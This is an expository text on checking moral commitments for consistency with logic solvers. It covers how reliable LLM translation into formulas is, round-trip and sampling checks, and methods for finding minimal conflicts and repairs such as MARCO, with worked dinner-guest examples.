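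The translations may also have hidden real conflicts. Answering the deontological questions about the library, Llama first called prioritizing busy branches more defensible than a rigid, even distribution. It then said that expanding only the busy branches can be seen as systemic discrimination, and recommended even distribution. In its third answer, it favored the busy branches again. The paper reports no conflict among these answers. The formulas use a different atom for the busy-branch policy in each answer, and the atoms for even distribution and moral approval also vary. By the standard the paper applies to the utilitarian library answers, at least one pair of these answers should probably count as a conflict. One could reply that Llama rejected expanding *only* the busy branches, and that this is compatible with giving them priority.

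Nokhiz and colleagues use a broader notion of inconsistency than unsatisfiability, one that includes "conflicting conditions" and "contradictory characteristics", and they don't report running a solver on the formulas. They acknowledge that the translation may lose nuance when answers are hedged or ambiguous, and that comparing pairs may miss subtler incoherence. They claim more broadly that a change in framing can change what a model recommends, which fits Llama's answers about the library. But the 78% is not a rate of logical contradiction, and the evidence doesn't show how much of it would remain with better translations.

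### How errors add up

If a translator gets each sentence right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get all 50 sentences in a list right only 61% of the time.

A solver can still return the right verdict on a list that contains a translation error. Suppose each sentence has a 1% chance of being mistranslated, and three of the sentences conflict. The chance that all three are translated correctly is 97%, however long the list is, so the solver will usually find this conflict. But each additional sentence could introduce a false conflict. If one error in ten does so, the chance of at least one false conflict is about 5% for 50 sentences and 39% for 500. The true increase may be steeper, because a faulty formula in a longer list has more formulas it could contradict.

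The calculation also makes the simplifying assumption that translation errors are independent. A translator who uses one atom for two kinds of discrimination may get every sentence about discrimination wrong. When errors cluster like this, more lists are free of errors than the calculation suggests, but the lists that do contain errors tend to contain several.

### How far to trust a reported conflict

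When a system flags a set of commitments as inconsistent, the chance that the flag is correct also depends on how common real conflicts are. Suppose 20 of 100 sets really conflict, and the system detects 90% of these but wrongly flags 15% of the other 80. It then flags 18 conflicting sets and 12 consistent ones, so only 18 of its 30 flags, or 60%, are correct.

The table varies the assumptions but keeps the detection rate at 90%.

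| Sets that really conflict | Consistent sets wrongly flagged | Flags | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 of 100 | 15% | 30 | 60% |
| 20 of 100 | 5% | 22 | 82% |
| 5 of 100 | 15% | about 19 | 24% |

In the first row, the system leaves 70 sets unflagged, and only 2 of them contain a conflict. A verdict of "no conflict" is therefore right 97% of the time, though partly because most sets were consistent to begin with.

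Liu and colleagues found that VeriTrans wrongly flagged only about 0.2% of satisfiable specifications. With the error rates they measured, almost every flag would mark a real conflict. But VeriTrans received its atoms in advance, and a system that has to choose its own will probably produce more false alarms.

False alarms can also distort comparisons between people or models. In the first row of the table, the system reports conflicts in 30% of the sets, although only 20% really conflict. If another model contradicted itself just as often but hedged more, and the translator handled hedged statements badly and wrongly flagged 25% of that model's consistent sets, the system would report conflicts in 38% of its sets. The model would seem less consistent only because it used words like "may" more often.

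## Testing a translation when no correct answer is known

Benchmarks such as *LogicSkills* come with correct formulas, but nobody has a correct set for a particular person's moral commitments, so an analyst has to look for translation errors indirectly.

### Translating the formula back

Back-translation, which the argument reconstruction engine AAR uses, turns a formula back into an ordinary sentence to compare with the original. It can expose a reversed arrow, a swapped symbol or a dropped qualifier. For example, if a translator writes "You must not open Ann's letter without her permission" as O¬*o*, the formula translates back as "You must not open Ann's letter", which omits "without her permission".

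Comparing the original sentence with an English version of the formula fails when the English hides the error. Suppose a speaker says "Breaking promises is wrong" and means it as a rule of thumb, but the translator writes ∀*x*(B*x*→W*x*). A language model may well turn this formula back into "Breaking promises is wrong", which matches the original. A fixed template would produce "For every act, if it breaks a promise, it is wrong", and the speaker could object to "every".

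*Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* gives an example from Monty, its system for translating statements about Java code. One candidate formula for inserting an element into a list caused an error when the element was null, Java's marker for a missing value. The back-translation contained only the claim that the element at the insertion position "equals the inserted element", and the judge gave the formula a perfect score.

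It takes less work to measure how many words the two sentences share. In VeriTrans, Liu and colleagues score this overlap, giving more weight to rare words. They acknowledge that the score doesn't test meaning, and a missing "not" would barely change it. Even so, 98.3% of formulas scoring at least 90% were equivalent to the correct one. But so were 54.1% of those scoring below 70%. Rejecting translations that scored below 75% removed about a third of them without improving the solver's verdicts, which were right 94.2% of the time for the rest and 94.46% for the full set.

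### The round trip

Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, add a step that lets a solver make the comparison:

1. A model translates a rule into a formula.
2. The model translates the formula into English without seeing the rule.
3. The model translates this English version into a second formula without seeing the first.
4. Z3 checks whether the two formulas are equivalent.

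If the two formulas differ, a model uses the rule, both formulas and the English version to identify the first step that changed the meaning. The system repairs that step, repeats the later ones and checks again, up to three times. Amrollahi and colleagues tested this on 150 traffic rules and 77 wildlife rules from Texas law. Every translation had to use a fixed vocabulary, one for traffic rules and another for wildlife rules.

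| Rules | Translating model | Diagnosing model | Equivalent before repair | Equivalent after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.7% | 85.3% |
| Traffic | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 61.3% | 82.7% |
| Traffic | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.3% | 90.7% |
| Wildlife | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.3% | 85.7% |
| Wildlife | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 67.1% | 78.9% |
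| Wildlife | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 67.1% | 94.7% |

The solver compares the second formula only with the first, not with the rule itself. If steps 2 and 3 work perfectly, the two formulas will be equivalent even if the first one mistranslates the rule. For example, O¬*o* becomes "You must not open Ann's letter", which becomes O¬*o* again, so the solver does not detect the missing permission. Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

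Passing is still some evidence of a good translation, perhaps because sentences that are hard to translate tend to go wrong at several steps. As a separate check, the researchers had a small language model compare each rule with its back-translation. After repairs, the model classified the two as unrelated or contradictory for about 15% of the rules that passed and 31% of those that failed. The figure for passing rules was also about 15% before any repairs, which suggests that repeated repairs did not just make the test easier to pass without improving the formulas.

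Failing the test is weak evidence of a bad translation. One of the researchers judged 25 of Claude's formulas without knowing which had passed, and rated 13 of the 14 that passed and 8 of the 11 that failed as faithful. The other four each had a minor error. So in most of the failures, the first formula was faithful and the meaning changed when it was translated back.

None of the repair methods worked on a few rules, including some with exceptions. For those with exceptions, the model restated the exception as a positive rule and then encoded the opposite of what the law meant. Moral rules with "unless" may cause the same error.

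### Comparing several translations

A round trip starts from one formula, so it cannot show that the original sentence has two meanings. To find ambiguities, an analyst can have a model translate the sentence several times and ask a solver whether the results are equivalent. For two formulas *A* and *B* and background facts *C*, this takes two queries:

- Is *C* ∧ *A* ∧ ¬*B* satisfiable?
- Is *C* ∧ *B* ∧ ¬*A* satisfiable?

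The formulas are equivalent, given the background facts, if both answers are "unsat". Any "sat" comes with a case on which they disagree.

Take "It is wrong to lie to a friend or a stranger who trusts you." The words "who trusts you" may apply to both people or only to the stranger. For a given lie, let *f* be "the listener is a friend", *s* "the listener is a stranger", *t* "the listener trusts you" and *w* "the lie is wrong". The two readings are:

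- *A*: ((*f*∨*s*)∧*t*)→*w*
- *B*: (*f*∨(*s*∧*t*))→*w*

*C* is ¬(*f*∧*s*), since nobody is both a friend and a stranger. The first query returns "sat" with *f* true and *s*, *t* and *w* false, which describes a harmless lie to a friend who doesn't trust you. *A* allows this lie but *B* doesn't. The second query returns "unsat", because *B* makes it wrong to lie to someone who trusts you, whether friend or stranger. *B* is therefore the stronger reading. The analyst can now ask, "Is it wrong to lie to a friend who doesn't trust you?"

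These queries work only if the translations use the same atoms. Otherwise the solver reports a difference even between translations that mean the same thing.

### VERIMED

Hall and Eiers built this test into VERIMED, their system for checking the requirements of a dialysis machine. They avoided the problem with atoms by fixing a vocabulary of 85 variables in advance. Claude Sonnet 4.6 translated each of the 64 requirements five times, and the solver found disagreements among the translations of 12. Two of those 12 requirements set different limits on air bubbles for flows of "0 to 200" and "200 to 400 mL/min", so it was unclear which limit applied at exactly 200.

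VERIMED gave the model the cases where its translations disagreed and prompted it to reword the requirement until the translations all agreed. This resolved all 12. The new wording assigns a flow of 200 to the lower range, which has the stricter limit.

Another rewording changed what the machine must do. The original requirement has a pump deliver an anticoagulant "at the set rate or set volume", while the new version has only "exactly the set rate". The translations now agree because the volume option was removed. VERIMED shows the final wording to the user, who can restore the option. Still, the figure of 12 out of 12 measures whether the translations agree, not whether the rewording kept the original meaning. The paper also lists 14 different encodings for this requirement, which is impossible with five samples, so its counts for individual requirements are doubtful.

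Hall and Eiers ran two other tests on the formulas. All 64 requirements passed a round-trip test. For a second device, a pump that lets patients control their own pain medication, 135 of 144 requirements passed at first, and the other nine passed after one repair.

The researchers also changed requirements on purpose, for instance by altering a limit or removing a condition, and checked whether the solver could distinguish the changed formula from the original. It did so in 249 of 256 cases. This shows that the formulas are detailed enough for such changes to matter, but the original formulas could still be wrong.

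In a further experiment, the researchers wrote one plausible defect into each requirement and had the model translate it again. The solver detected 63 of the 64 defects. Every altered set of requirements was still satisfiable, so a consistency check alone would have found none of the defects. One defect reversed what the machine should do when the fluid was too cold, which was to disconnect the patient's dialyzer and sound an alarm. The solver missed one change that the available vocabulary could not express. Similarly, a moral vocabulary with a single atom for lying could not capture a change from "lies" to "white lies".

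Hall and Eiers describe all these tests as indirect signals of faithfulness. For example, *Spec-Harness* (2026) uses tests and deliberate changes to score specifications of computer programs. At one threshold, its score matched human raters' judgment for 67 of 100 specifications.

### Errors that all the translations share

Repeated translation compares formulas only with one another, not with the original sentence. If a model translates "Breaking promises is wrong" as a strict universal rule every time, the formulas are equivalent and the solver reports no problem, whether there are five samples or fifty.

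Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, collected trivia and science questions on which a model gave the same wrong answer in its main response and in 15 further samples. They then tested a method that treats variation among samples as a sign of error. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the method scored 0.82 to 0.92 at detecting wrong answers that varied between samples, but only 0.36 to 0.54 at detecting those that didn't. Larger models made fewer errors that varied, but repeated errors did not become rarer.

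Using a different model helps more than taking more samples from the same one. Llama-3.1-70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B repeated one. Models may share more errors when they formalize moral sentences, since they have probably all learned from textbooks that translate "Lying is wrong" as ∀*x*(L*x*→W*x*).

### Requiring three translations to agree

*A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025) describes a system developed at Amazon Web Services that checks a chatbot's answers against a company's policy. A language model first translates the policy into rules. When the chatbot answers a question, three models each translate the answer into premises and a conclusion, and a solver compares their translations. If they agree, the solver tests whether the conclusion follows from the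 policy and the premises, and the system approves the answer only if it does.

The 2025 paper reports a "soundness" of more than 99%. A later version by An, Bayless and colleagues defines soundness as the share of all decisions that are not mistaken approvals. It gives results for 563 answers, each checked three times, for a total of 1,689 decisions:

| Agreement required | Correct answers approved (of 1,131) | Other answers approved (of 558) | Soundness |
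|---|---|---|---|
| Single translation | 317 | 27 | 98.4% |
| Two of three | 191 | 14 | 99.2% |
| Three of three | 169 | 10 | 99.4% |

When full agreement was required, the system approved only 14.9% of the correct answers, leaving 962 unapproved. A system that approved nothing would have a soundness of 100%. For anyone who relies on an approval, the relevant figure is the share of approvals that were mistaken, which was 10 of 179, or about one in 18. Requiring agreement removed 17 of the 27 mistaken approvals but also 148 of the 317 correct ones. An and colleagues consider this trade-off reasonable for a company that can revise an answer or pass the customer to a human agent.

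No person had reviewed the policy rules in this test. In a separate study, people spent several hours correcting the rules for an airline's refund policy. On 62 test questions, mistaken approvals fell from two to none, and the share of correct answers approved rose from 25% to 45.5%. About a third of the questions had not been used to make the corrections.

One error was a false conflict. The policy says that passengers who don't travel on a flight that operated get no refund, but it lists exceptions, such as being denied boarding. The model had translated both passages as strict rules, so they contradicted each other when a passenger was denied boarding. A test question about such a passenger exposed the error.

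### Asking the speaker

In an inference test, the tester asks the speaker whether they accept a consequence of the formula. This applies the criteria of correctness and completeness one case at a time, and it can catch errors that every translation shares. For instance, if the formula says that breaking a promise is always wrong, it follows that it is wrong to break a promise in order to save a life. Someone who treats promise-keeping as a rule of thumb will reject that consequence.

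*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) describes a program that chooses which questions to ask the user. It looks for formulas about the order of events, such as a rule that a robot must deliver each object before picking up another. The program keeps every formula that fits the user's answers so far, finds a case on which two of these formulas give different results, and asks whether that case is acceptable. Either answer eliminates at least one formula. In tests, the program found all 36 target formulas when it compared all the candidates. After ten initial examples, it needed an average of 6.2 more questions, with up to 5.1 million candidates.

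The user in these tests was a program that knew the right formula and never made a mistake. Monty's researchers also simulated the user. A real person could make a mistake, and one wrong answer would permanently eliminate the right formula.

People may also reject a consequence of a correct formula. Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (2026) argue in *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* that valid conclusions differ systematically from the inferences people usually make and accept. If all lies are wrong and Ann told one, it follows that some lies are wrong. A speaker may still object, because "some lies are wrong" suggests that others are fine. Asking instead whether Ann's lie was wrong avoids this problem.

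A speaker may also reject a consequence because their commitments really conflict, as in the case of the young vandals' parents. The analyst might then weaken the formula until the conflict disappears. To avoid this, the analyst can first ask what the speaker meant the sentence to cover, and test the formula only on situations that the speaker's other commitments don't mention.

### Showing people the formulas

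One way to check a translation is to ask the speaker or an expert to read the formulas. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested how well people do this. They gave 62 people rules for a team of robots and asked whether any plan that followed the rules would win a game of capture the flag. Participants chose from three possible answers and were right 45% of the time on average. They tended to approve the rules, so they were usually right when the rules guaranteed a win and usually wrong when the rules allowed a loss. They were almost as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones.

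Participants saw the rules as formulas, indented English or a decision tree, and the format made no significant difference. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) reports that explanations written by a language model made such formulas easier to understand, but people can find a formula clear and still misjudge what it allows.

These rules involved time limits, which most moral principles don't. In *A User Study for Evaluation of Formal Verification Results* (2023), conducted at the engineering company Bosch, 51% of participants found it hard to identify inconsistent specifications. One safety engineer said errors are much easier to spot in formulas built only from connectives such as "and" and "not" than in formulas about time. Reviewers of moral formulas may therefore do better than Siu and colleagues' participants. An analyst can test a reviewer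 by mixing in a few deliberately wrong formulas and counting how many the reviewer approves.

### When the speaker hasn't decided

The evidence for these methods comes mostly from technical and legal rules. Hall and Eiers limit their claims to requirements for medical devices, and Amrollahi and colleagues say that other genres would need further testing. Both teams fixed the vocabulary in advance, so their tests don't cover choosing it, which seems to be the hardest part of translating moral commitments.

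Technical ambiguities also differ from moral ones. An engineer can decide which air limit applies at exactly 200 mL/min, and an airline can decide who gets a refund. But a speaker who says that it is wrong to lie to a friend or a stranger who trusts you may never have thought about friends who don't trust them. If so, neither reading is what the speaker meant, and a program that rewords the sentence until all its translations agree gives the speaker a commitment they don't have. Roy and Huang's method has the same problem because it assumes that users already know what they mean. Asking the speaker what they meant may also prompt them to form a view on the spot. That is fine if the analyst records the view as a new commitment, but the speaker should be free to answer "I don't know".

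If the speaker remains undecided, the analyst can keep both readings. *Safe Autoformalization* (2026) describes a method that generates several formulas for an ambiguous statement and orders them by which implies which, so that the intended reading lies between a stronger and a weaker one. For consistency checking, this ordering saves a lot of work. Ten sentences with two readings each have 1,024 combinations, but if one reading of each sentence implies the other, two runs of the solver are often enough:

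- If the weakest readings are inconsistent together, so is every other combination, and the conflict doesn't depend on the ambiguities.
- If the strongest readings are satisfiable together, so is every other combination, and no choice of readings produces a conflict.

Otherwise, the result depends on decisions the speaker hasn't made. Suppose the speaker sees nothing wrong with having lied to a friend, Max. If Max trusted the speaker, this judgment contradicts both *A* and *B*. If Max didn't, it contradicts only *B*, so the speaker is inconsistent only if they decide that lying to a friend is wrong even when the friend doesn't trust them.

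## Finding the smallest conflicts and the smallest repairs

Once the formulas have passed these tests, an analyst can use a solver to answer several questions about them, each with a satisfiability check. In this table, *C* stands for the background facts and *M* for those facts together with all the commitments.

| Question | What the solver checks | Meaning of "unsat" |
|---|---|---|
| Are the commitments consistent with the facts? | *M* | They conflict. |
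| Does φ follow? | *M* ∧ ¬φ | It follows. |
| Is the rule "if *p*, then *q*" idle? | *C* ∧ *p* | The rule never applies. |
| Can anyone break that rule? | *C* ∧ *p* ∧ ¬*q* | The facts already exclude a violation. |
| Is the commitment *r* redundant? | (*M* without *r*) ∧ ¬*r* | The other statements imply *r*. |

Hall and Eiers used Z3 to answer these questions about their dialysis machine. The 64 requirements were consistent, each could be violated, and none of the 39 conditional ones was idle. The dinner guest could easily have an idle rule, such as "If I eat the roast and cause no suffering, I ought to praise the cook." Its condition is *e*∧¬*s*, which F1 (*e*→*s*) rules out. An idle rule isn't necessarily a mistake, since this one would apply if the roast were made of mushrooms.

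### Why the consistency check comes first

Everything follows from an inconsistent set, so the answers to the other questions can be misleading. The guest holds A1 (O¬(*s*∧*v*)), A2 (P*e*) and A3 (O*e*), and the facts are F1 and F2 (*e*→*v*). Suppose an analyst working in standard deontic logic (KD) skips the consistency check and asks whether A3 is redundant. The other four statements are already inconsistent, so the solver returns "unsat". The analyst would conclude that the guest's other views imply a duty to eat the roast, but the same test would show that they imply any duty, including a duty to throw the roast out of the window. The solver also reports that A2 is redundant. This is correct, because O*e* implies P*e* by axiom D, but the test would have given the same answer if it were not.

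Some logics can draw limited conclusions from an inconsistent set of statements. In *A Framework for Inconsistency-tolerant Reasoning with Sets of Models*, Hatab, Sauerwald and Thimm (2025) use several interpretations at once, chosen so that each formula is true in at least one of them. They rank these collections of interpretations, for instance by size or by how much the interpretations differ, and use the ranking to define what follows. An analyst who wants to explain the conflict still needs to identify the statements responsible for it.

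### Minimal conflicts and minimal repairs

A minimal unsatisfiable subset (MUS) is an inconsistent set of statements that becomes satisfiable when any one of them is removed. A minimal correction set (MCS) is a set of statements whose removal makes the rest satisfiable, when removing only some of them would not. We can call an MUS a conflict and an MCS a repair.

In KD, with F1 and F2 true in every world, the dinner example has two conflicts and four repairs:

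- Conflicts: {A1, A2, F1, F2} and {A1, A3, F1, F2}.
- Repairs: {A1}, {F1}, {F2} and {A2, A3}.

Both conflicts are inconsistent because A1, F1 and F2 together imply O¬*e*, which contradicts A2 and A3. To check that they are minimal, we can use models with a single world that is its own ideal world. In such a model, O*p*, P*p* and *p* always have the same truth value, so we only need to choose values for *e*, *s* and *v*.

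| Removed | *e* | *s* | *v* | Statements that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | true | true | true | A2, A3, F1, F2 |
| F1 | true | false | true | A1, A2, A3, F2 |
| F2 | true | true | false | A1, A2, A3, F1 |
| A2 and A3 | false | false | false | A1, F1, F2 |

Removing A1, F1 or F2 from the conflict {A1, A2, F1, F2} leaves a set that one of the first three rows satisfies, and removing A2 leaves a set that the last row satisfies. The same rows work for {A1, A3, F1, F2}.

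The table also shows that each of the four repairs restores consistency. The repair {A2, A3} is minimal because removing only A2 leaves the conflict that includes A3, and removing only A3 leaves the conflict that includes A2. There are no other conflicts, since any inconsistent subset must include A1, F1, F2 and at least one of A2 and A3.

A set is "minimal" here if it has no unnecessary members, even if other sets are smaller. For example, {A2, A3} is a minimal repair although {A1} has fewer members.

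If the guest also believes that one ought to thank the host, no repair removes this commitment, because it belongs to no conflict. O*e* follows if the guest removes A1, and O¬*e* follows if the guest removes A2 and A3. Someone who accepts only what follows after every repair would therefore keep the duty to thank the host and draw no conclusion about eating the roast.

### Every repair hits every conflict

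A hitting set for a collection of sets contains at least one member of each one. {A1}, {F1} and {F2} each hit both of the guest's conflicts. {A2, A3} hits one conflict with A2 and the other with A3.

This is true in general, because a repair that missed a conflict would leave the whole conflict in place, and what remained would still be inconsistent. Conversely, removing a set that hits every conflict leaves none intact, so it restores consistency. The repairs are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the conflicts, and the conflicts are also the minimal hitting sets of the repairs. For example, any set that hits the repairs {A1}, {F1}, {F2} and {A2, A3} must contain A1, F1, F2 and either A2 or A3.

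*Fast, Flexible MUS Enumeration* (Liffiton, Previti and colleagues, 2015) traces this duality to work on diagnosing faulty equipment by Raymond Reiter and by Johan de Kleer and Brian Williams. An engineer diagnosing a machine looks for small sets of components whose failure would explain the readings. These sets correspond to repairs. The conflicts are sets of components that could not all be working, given the readings. The duality is useful because a program that has found all the conflicts can calculate the repairs without running the logic solver again.

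### Finding one conflict by deletion

The simplest way to find a conflict is to start from an inconsistent set and try leaving out each statement in turn:

```
shrink(S):                          # S is inconsistent
    M = S
    for each statement c in S:
        if M without c is inconsistent:
            M = M without c
    return M
```

On the dinner example, the program runs as follows:

| Statement tried | Remaining statements | Solver | Action |
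|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | A2, A3, F1, F2 | sat | keep A1 |
| A2 | A1, A3, F1, F2 | unsat | drop A2 |
| A3 | A1, F1, F2 | sat | keep A3 |
| F1 | A1, A3, F2 | sat | keep F1 |
| F2 | A1, A3, F1 | sat | keep F2 |

The result is {A1, A3, F1, F2}. If the program had tried A3 before A2, it would have returned {A1, A2, F1, F2}. An analyst who runs it only once could therefore tell the guest that the promise is the problem and never mention that the permission in A2 causes a conflict too.

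One pass is enough because when the program keeps a statement, the others in *M* are satisfiable, and they stay satisfiable if the program later drops some of them. If the solver returns "unknown", the program should keep the statement so that the result is still inconsistent, though perhaps not minimal.

Shrinking takes one check per statement, so a list of 100 commitments takes 100 checks even if the conflict has only four members. *Hypergraph Neural Networks Accelerate MUS Enumeration* (2026) uses a neural network to propose a conflict first. If the proposal is already minimal, confirming this takes one check per member, or four in this example. A wrong proposal wastes time but cannot produce a wrong result, because the solver still checks it.

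### Finding all of them with MARCO

Liffiton and colleagues describe an algorithm called MARCO that finds every conflict and every repair. It repeats four steps:

1. Choose a subset of the statements whose status is still unknown.
2. Ask the solver whether the subset is satisfiable.
3. If it is inconsistent, shrink it to a conflict. If it is satisfiable, grow it by adding statements one at a time, skipping any that would make it inconsistent. The statements left out at the end form a repair.
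4. Mark every subset whose status is now known. Any set that contains a conflict is inconsistent, and any part of a satisfiable set is satisfiable.

The guest's five statements have 32 subsets. Here is one possible run, which always tries statements in the order A1, A2, A3, F1, F2:

| Subset chosen | Solver | Result | Subsets newly settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | unsat | conflict {A1, A3, F1, F2} | 2 |
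| {A1, A2, F1, F2} | unsat | conflict {A1, A2, F1, F2} | 1 |
| {A2} | sat | grows to {A1, A2, A3, F1}; repair {F2} | 16 |
| {F2} | sat | grows to {A1, A2, A3, F2}; repair {F1} | 8 |
| {F1, F2} | sat | grows to {A1, F1, F2}; repair {A2, A3} | 2 |
| {A2, F1, F2} | sat | grows to {A2, A3, F1, F2}; repair {A1} | 3 |

After six rounds, the program knows the status of all 32 subsets and stops.

MARCO represents the subsets it has yet to check with a propositional formula, because a list of them would be far too long for a large set. The formula has one atom per statement, and a true atom means that the statement is in the subset. After finding a conflict, MARCO adds the condition that at least one of the conflict's statements is absent, and after finding a repair, it adds that at least one of the repair's statements is present. An ordinary SAT solver then chooses the next subset by looking for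 a model of the formula. The commitments themselves can be in another logic, such as KD, as long as some solver can test their satisfiability.

### How many conflicts there can be

No minimal conflict contains another, so by Sperner's theorem *n* statements have at most as many minimal conflicts as there are ways to choose half of the statements (rounding down if *n* is odd). That limit is 10 for 5 statements, 184,756 for 20 and about 126 trillion for 50. The same limit applies to minimal repairs.

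Real sets usually stay far below the limit but can still have too many conflicts to read. In *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026) gave people 19 goals for a family's afternoon that would not all fit. These goals had 224 minimal conflicts and 313 minimal repairs.

A few conflicts can also have many repairs. If a speaker makes two contradictory statements on each of ten unrelated topics, there are ten conflicts. Every repair removes one statement per topic, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 repairs. In such cases the analyst should show the conflicts and let the speaker resolve each one separately.

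MARCO outputs each conflict as soon as it finds it, which helps when there are too many to find them all. CAMUS, an older algorithm, has to find every repair before it can output a single conflict, which may take too long.

### Why a solver's core may be too large

Many solvers return an unsatisfiable core along with "unsat", but that core may still need shrinking. *SMT Solver Outputs*, part of a tutorial for the solver cvc5, explains that a core need not be minimal. Solvers try to keep it small, but generally without running extra checks.

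The core usually consists of the statements that the solver used in its proof, and a proof can take a detour. For example, a solver could reason about the dinner guest like this:

1. By A2, there is an ideal world where the guest eats the roast.
2. By A3, the guest eats the roast in that world.
3. By F1 and F2, the guest causes serious and easily avoidable suffering there.
4. By A1, the guest doesn't, which is a contradiction.

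The proof is correct and uses all five statements, but step 2 is unnecessary because A2 implies it. Giving up only A2 or only A3 leaves a contradiction, though someone who took this core for a minimal conflict might think either would be enough. An analyst should therefore shrink the core before showing it to anyone. Shrinking the core is also faster than shrinking the full list, because the core is usually much shorter.

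### What changes when rules have exceptions

The methods above all rely on an inconsistent set staying inconsistent when we add more statements. This holds in classical logic and KD, but not in answer set programming (ASP), where a new fact can supply an exception.

Take two rules from the earlier program about lies: R3, by which a lie is wrong unless something excuses it, and R4, by which saving a life excuses a lie. A speaker tells a lie *b* that saves a life and says that it was not wrong. The speaker also says both that the lie was brave and that it was not. The program contains R3, R4 and these facts:

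- lie(*b*), saves_life(*b*), −wrong(*b*)
- brave(*b*), −brave(*b*)

The only real conflict is between the two claims about bravery. Suppose the deletion program first tries removing saves_life(*b*). The rest is still inconsistent because of that conflict, so the program drops saves_life(*b*). Now nothing excuses the lie, so R3 yields wrong(*b*), which contradicts −wrong(*b*). The program then drops both claims about bravery, because the rest is still inconsistent without them. It ends with {lie(*b*), R3, −wrong(*b*)}, which is a false conflict because the program deleted the speaker's excuse.

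Brewka, Thimm and Ulbricht (2017), in *Strong Inconsistency in Nonmonotonic Reasoning*, solve this problem with a stricter definition. A subset is strongly inconsistent if it stays inconsistent no matter which other statements from the full set we add. {lie(*b*), R3, −wrong(*b*)} is not strongly inconsistent, because adding saves_life(*b*) and R4 makes it consistent. The only minimal strongly inconsistent set is {brave(*b*), −brave(*b*)}. Brewka and colleagues prove that with this definition, the minimal repairs are again the minimal hitting sets of the conflicts.

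Adding a statement can also repair an ASP program. In the earlier example, Ann is to blame unless Ben is, Ben unless Cem is, and Cem unless Ann is. These rules, which have the same structure as one of Brewka and colleagues' examples, have no answer set. If we add that Ann is to blame unless Dan is, and nothing implies that Dan is to blame, there is an answer set in which Ann and Ben are to blame. But Brewka and colleagues point out that it is often unclear how to choose and justify an addition. A program that looks for one may add an excuse that the speaker never had.

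Ordinary deletion is still safe if it removes only hard constraints, which are ASP rules without a head. A hard constraint can eliminate answer sets but never create one, so adding constraints cannot restore consistency. In *From Errors to Proofs*, Sarkar (2026) uses deletion this way, without changing the facts or the rule that generates possible solutions.

### From formulas back to sentences

A sentence can produce several formulas, and many solvers split these into clauses, which join atoms or their negations with "or". Suppose F1 and F2 both came from the sentence "Eating this roast causes serious animal suffering that is easily avoidable." A conflict listed as clauses might then include only part of that sentence.

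Grouping prevents this by keeping or removing all the formulas from one sentence together. If F1 and F2 form the group F, the conflicts are {A1, A2, F} and {A1, A3, F}, and the repairs are {A1}, {F} and {A2, A3}. The translator gives each sentence an extra atom *y* as a switch and replaces every formula φ from that sentence with *y*→φ. The solver includes the sentence by assuming that *y* is true and leaves it out by dropping that assumption.

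Grouping loses some detail. A guest who accepts that the pig suffered but denies that the suffering was easily avoidable would keep F1 and reject F2. An analyst can first find the conflicts between whole sentences, then split a sentence when the speaker wants to keep part of it.

*Generalizing Redundancy in Propositional Logic* (2012) also allows for a background group of statements that no repair may include. If F1 and F2 are in the background, the guest's conflicts shrink to {A1, A2} and {A1, A3}, which are easier to read. But the repairs {F1} and {F2} disappear, so the guest can no longer respond by disputing the facts. Only statements that the speaker accepts without question belong in the background. If the background contradicts itself, the minimal conflict is the empty set, which means the inconsistency does not depend on the commitments.

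Each group should keep a link to the original wording and a note of who supplied it. The analyst could then present the conflict between A1 and A2 as follows:

| Statement | Source |
|---|---|
| "I ought not to cause serious animal suffering that is easily avoidable." | the guest |
| "I may eat the roast." | the guest |
| Eating the roast causes serious animal suffering. | added by the analyst |
| That suffering is easily avoidable. | added by the analyst |

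The guest can see that half of the conflict consists of premises they never stated. The original wording also makes translation errors easier to find. If the sentences seem compatible when read side by side, one of the formulas is probably wrong, and there are only four to check. Statements that appear in every conflict are good ones to check first. A1, F1 and F2 are in both of the guest's conflicts, so a mistake in any of them could have produced both.

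### Putting conflicts into words

Several systems from 2026 use a language model to explain minimal conflicts. In Fouilhé and colleagues' planning system, the system lists the conflicts when a user asks why a set of goals is impossible, and the repairs when they ask how to make it possible. GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, interprets the question and turns the solver's result into a reply such as "You'd need to cancel the sports match."

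Fouilhé and colleagues tested the system on 131 people, who had 15 minutes to choose the most valuable set of goals that would fit into the afternoon. About half used the language model, and the others chose from fixed questions and received answers built from templates. The two groups scored about the same, averaging 20.8 and 20.5 out of a possible 27. People using the language model rated the explanations more helpful. The researchers didn't measure whether the model's summaries were correct, so the higher ratings may reflect how pleasant the replies were to read.

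Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2026), in *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces*, give the model more structure. In one example, a student on a six-semester degree asks why they can't postpone Programming Fundamentals until semester 4. The minimal conflict has nine members, including the student's request. A compulsory operating systems course runs only in autumn. It requires one of two other courses, both of which run only in spring and require Programming Fundamentals. A student who took Programming Fundamentals in semester 4 could therefore take one of those two in semester 6 at the earliest, and no autumn semester would remain for operating systems.

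Lera-Leri and colleagues' program writes each member of the conflict as a sentence, using templates prepared by an expert, and builds a graph by linking any two members that share a variable. The language model writes its explanation from this graph. The researchers found that the graph helped the model include more of the relevant reasons and make fewer errors.

They also prove that the graph of a minimal conflict is always connected. Satisfiable formulas that share no atoms are satisfiable together, so if the graph had two disconnected parts, at least one part would be inconsistent by itself and the whole set would not be minimal. In the dinner example, F1 links A1 and A2 through *s* and *e*, and F2 links them through *v* and *e*. An explanation can follow these links from eating the roast to the suffering it causes and then to the duty not to cause it.

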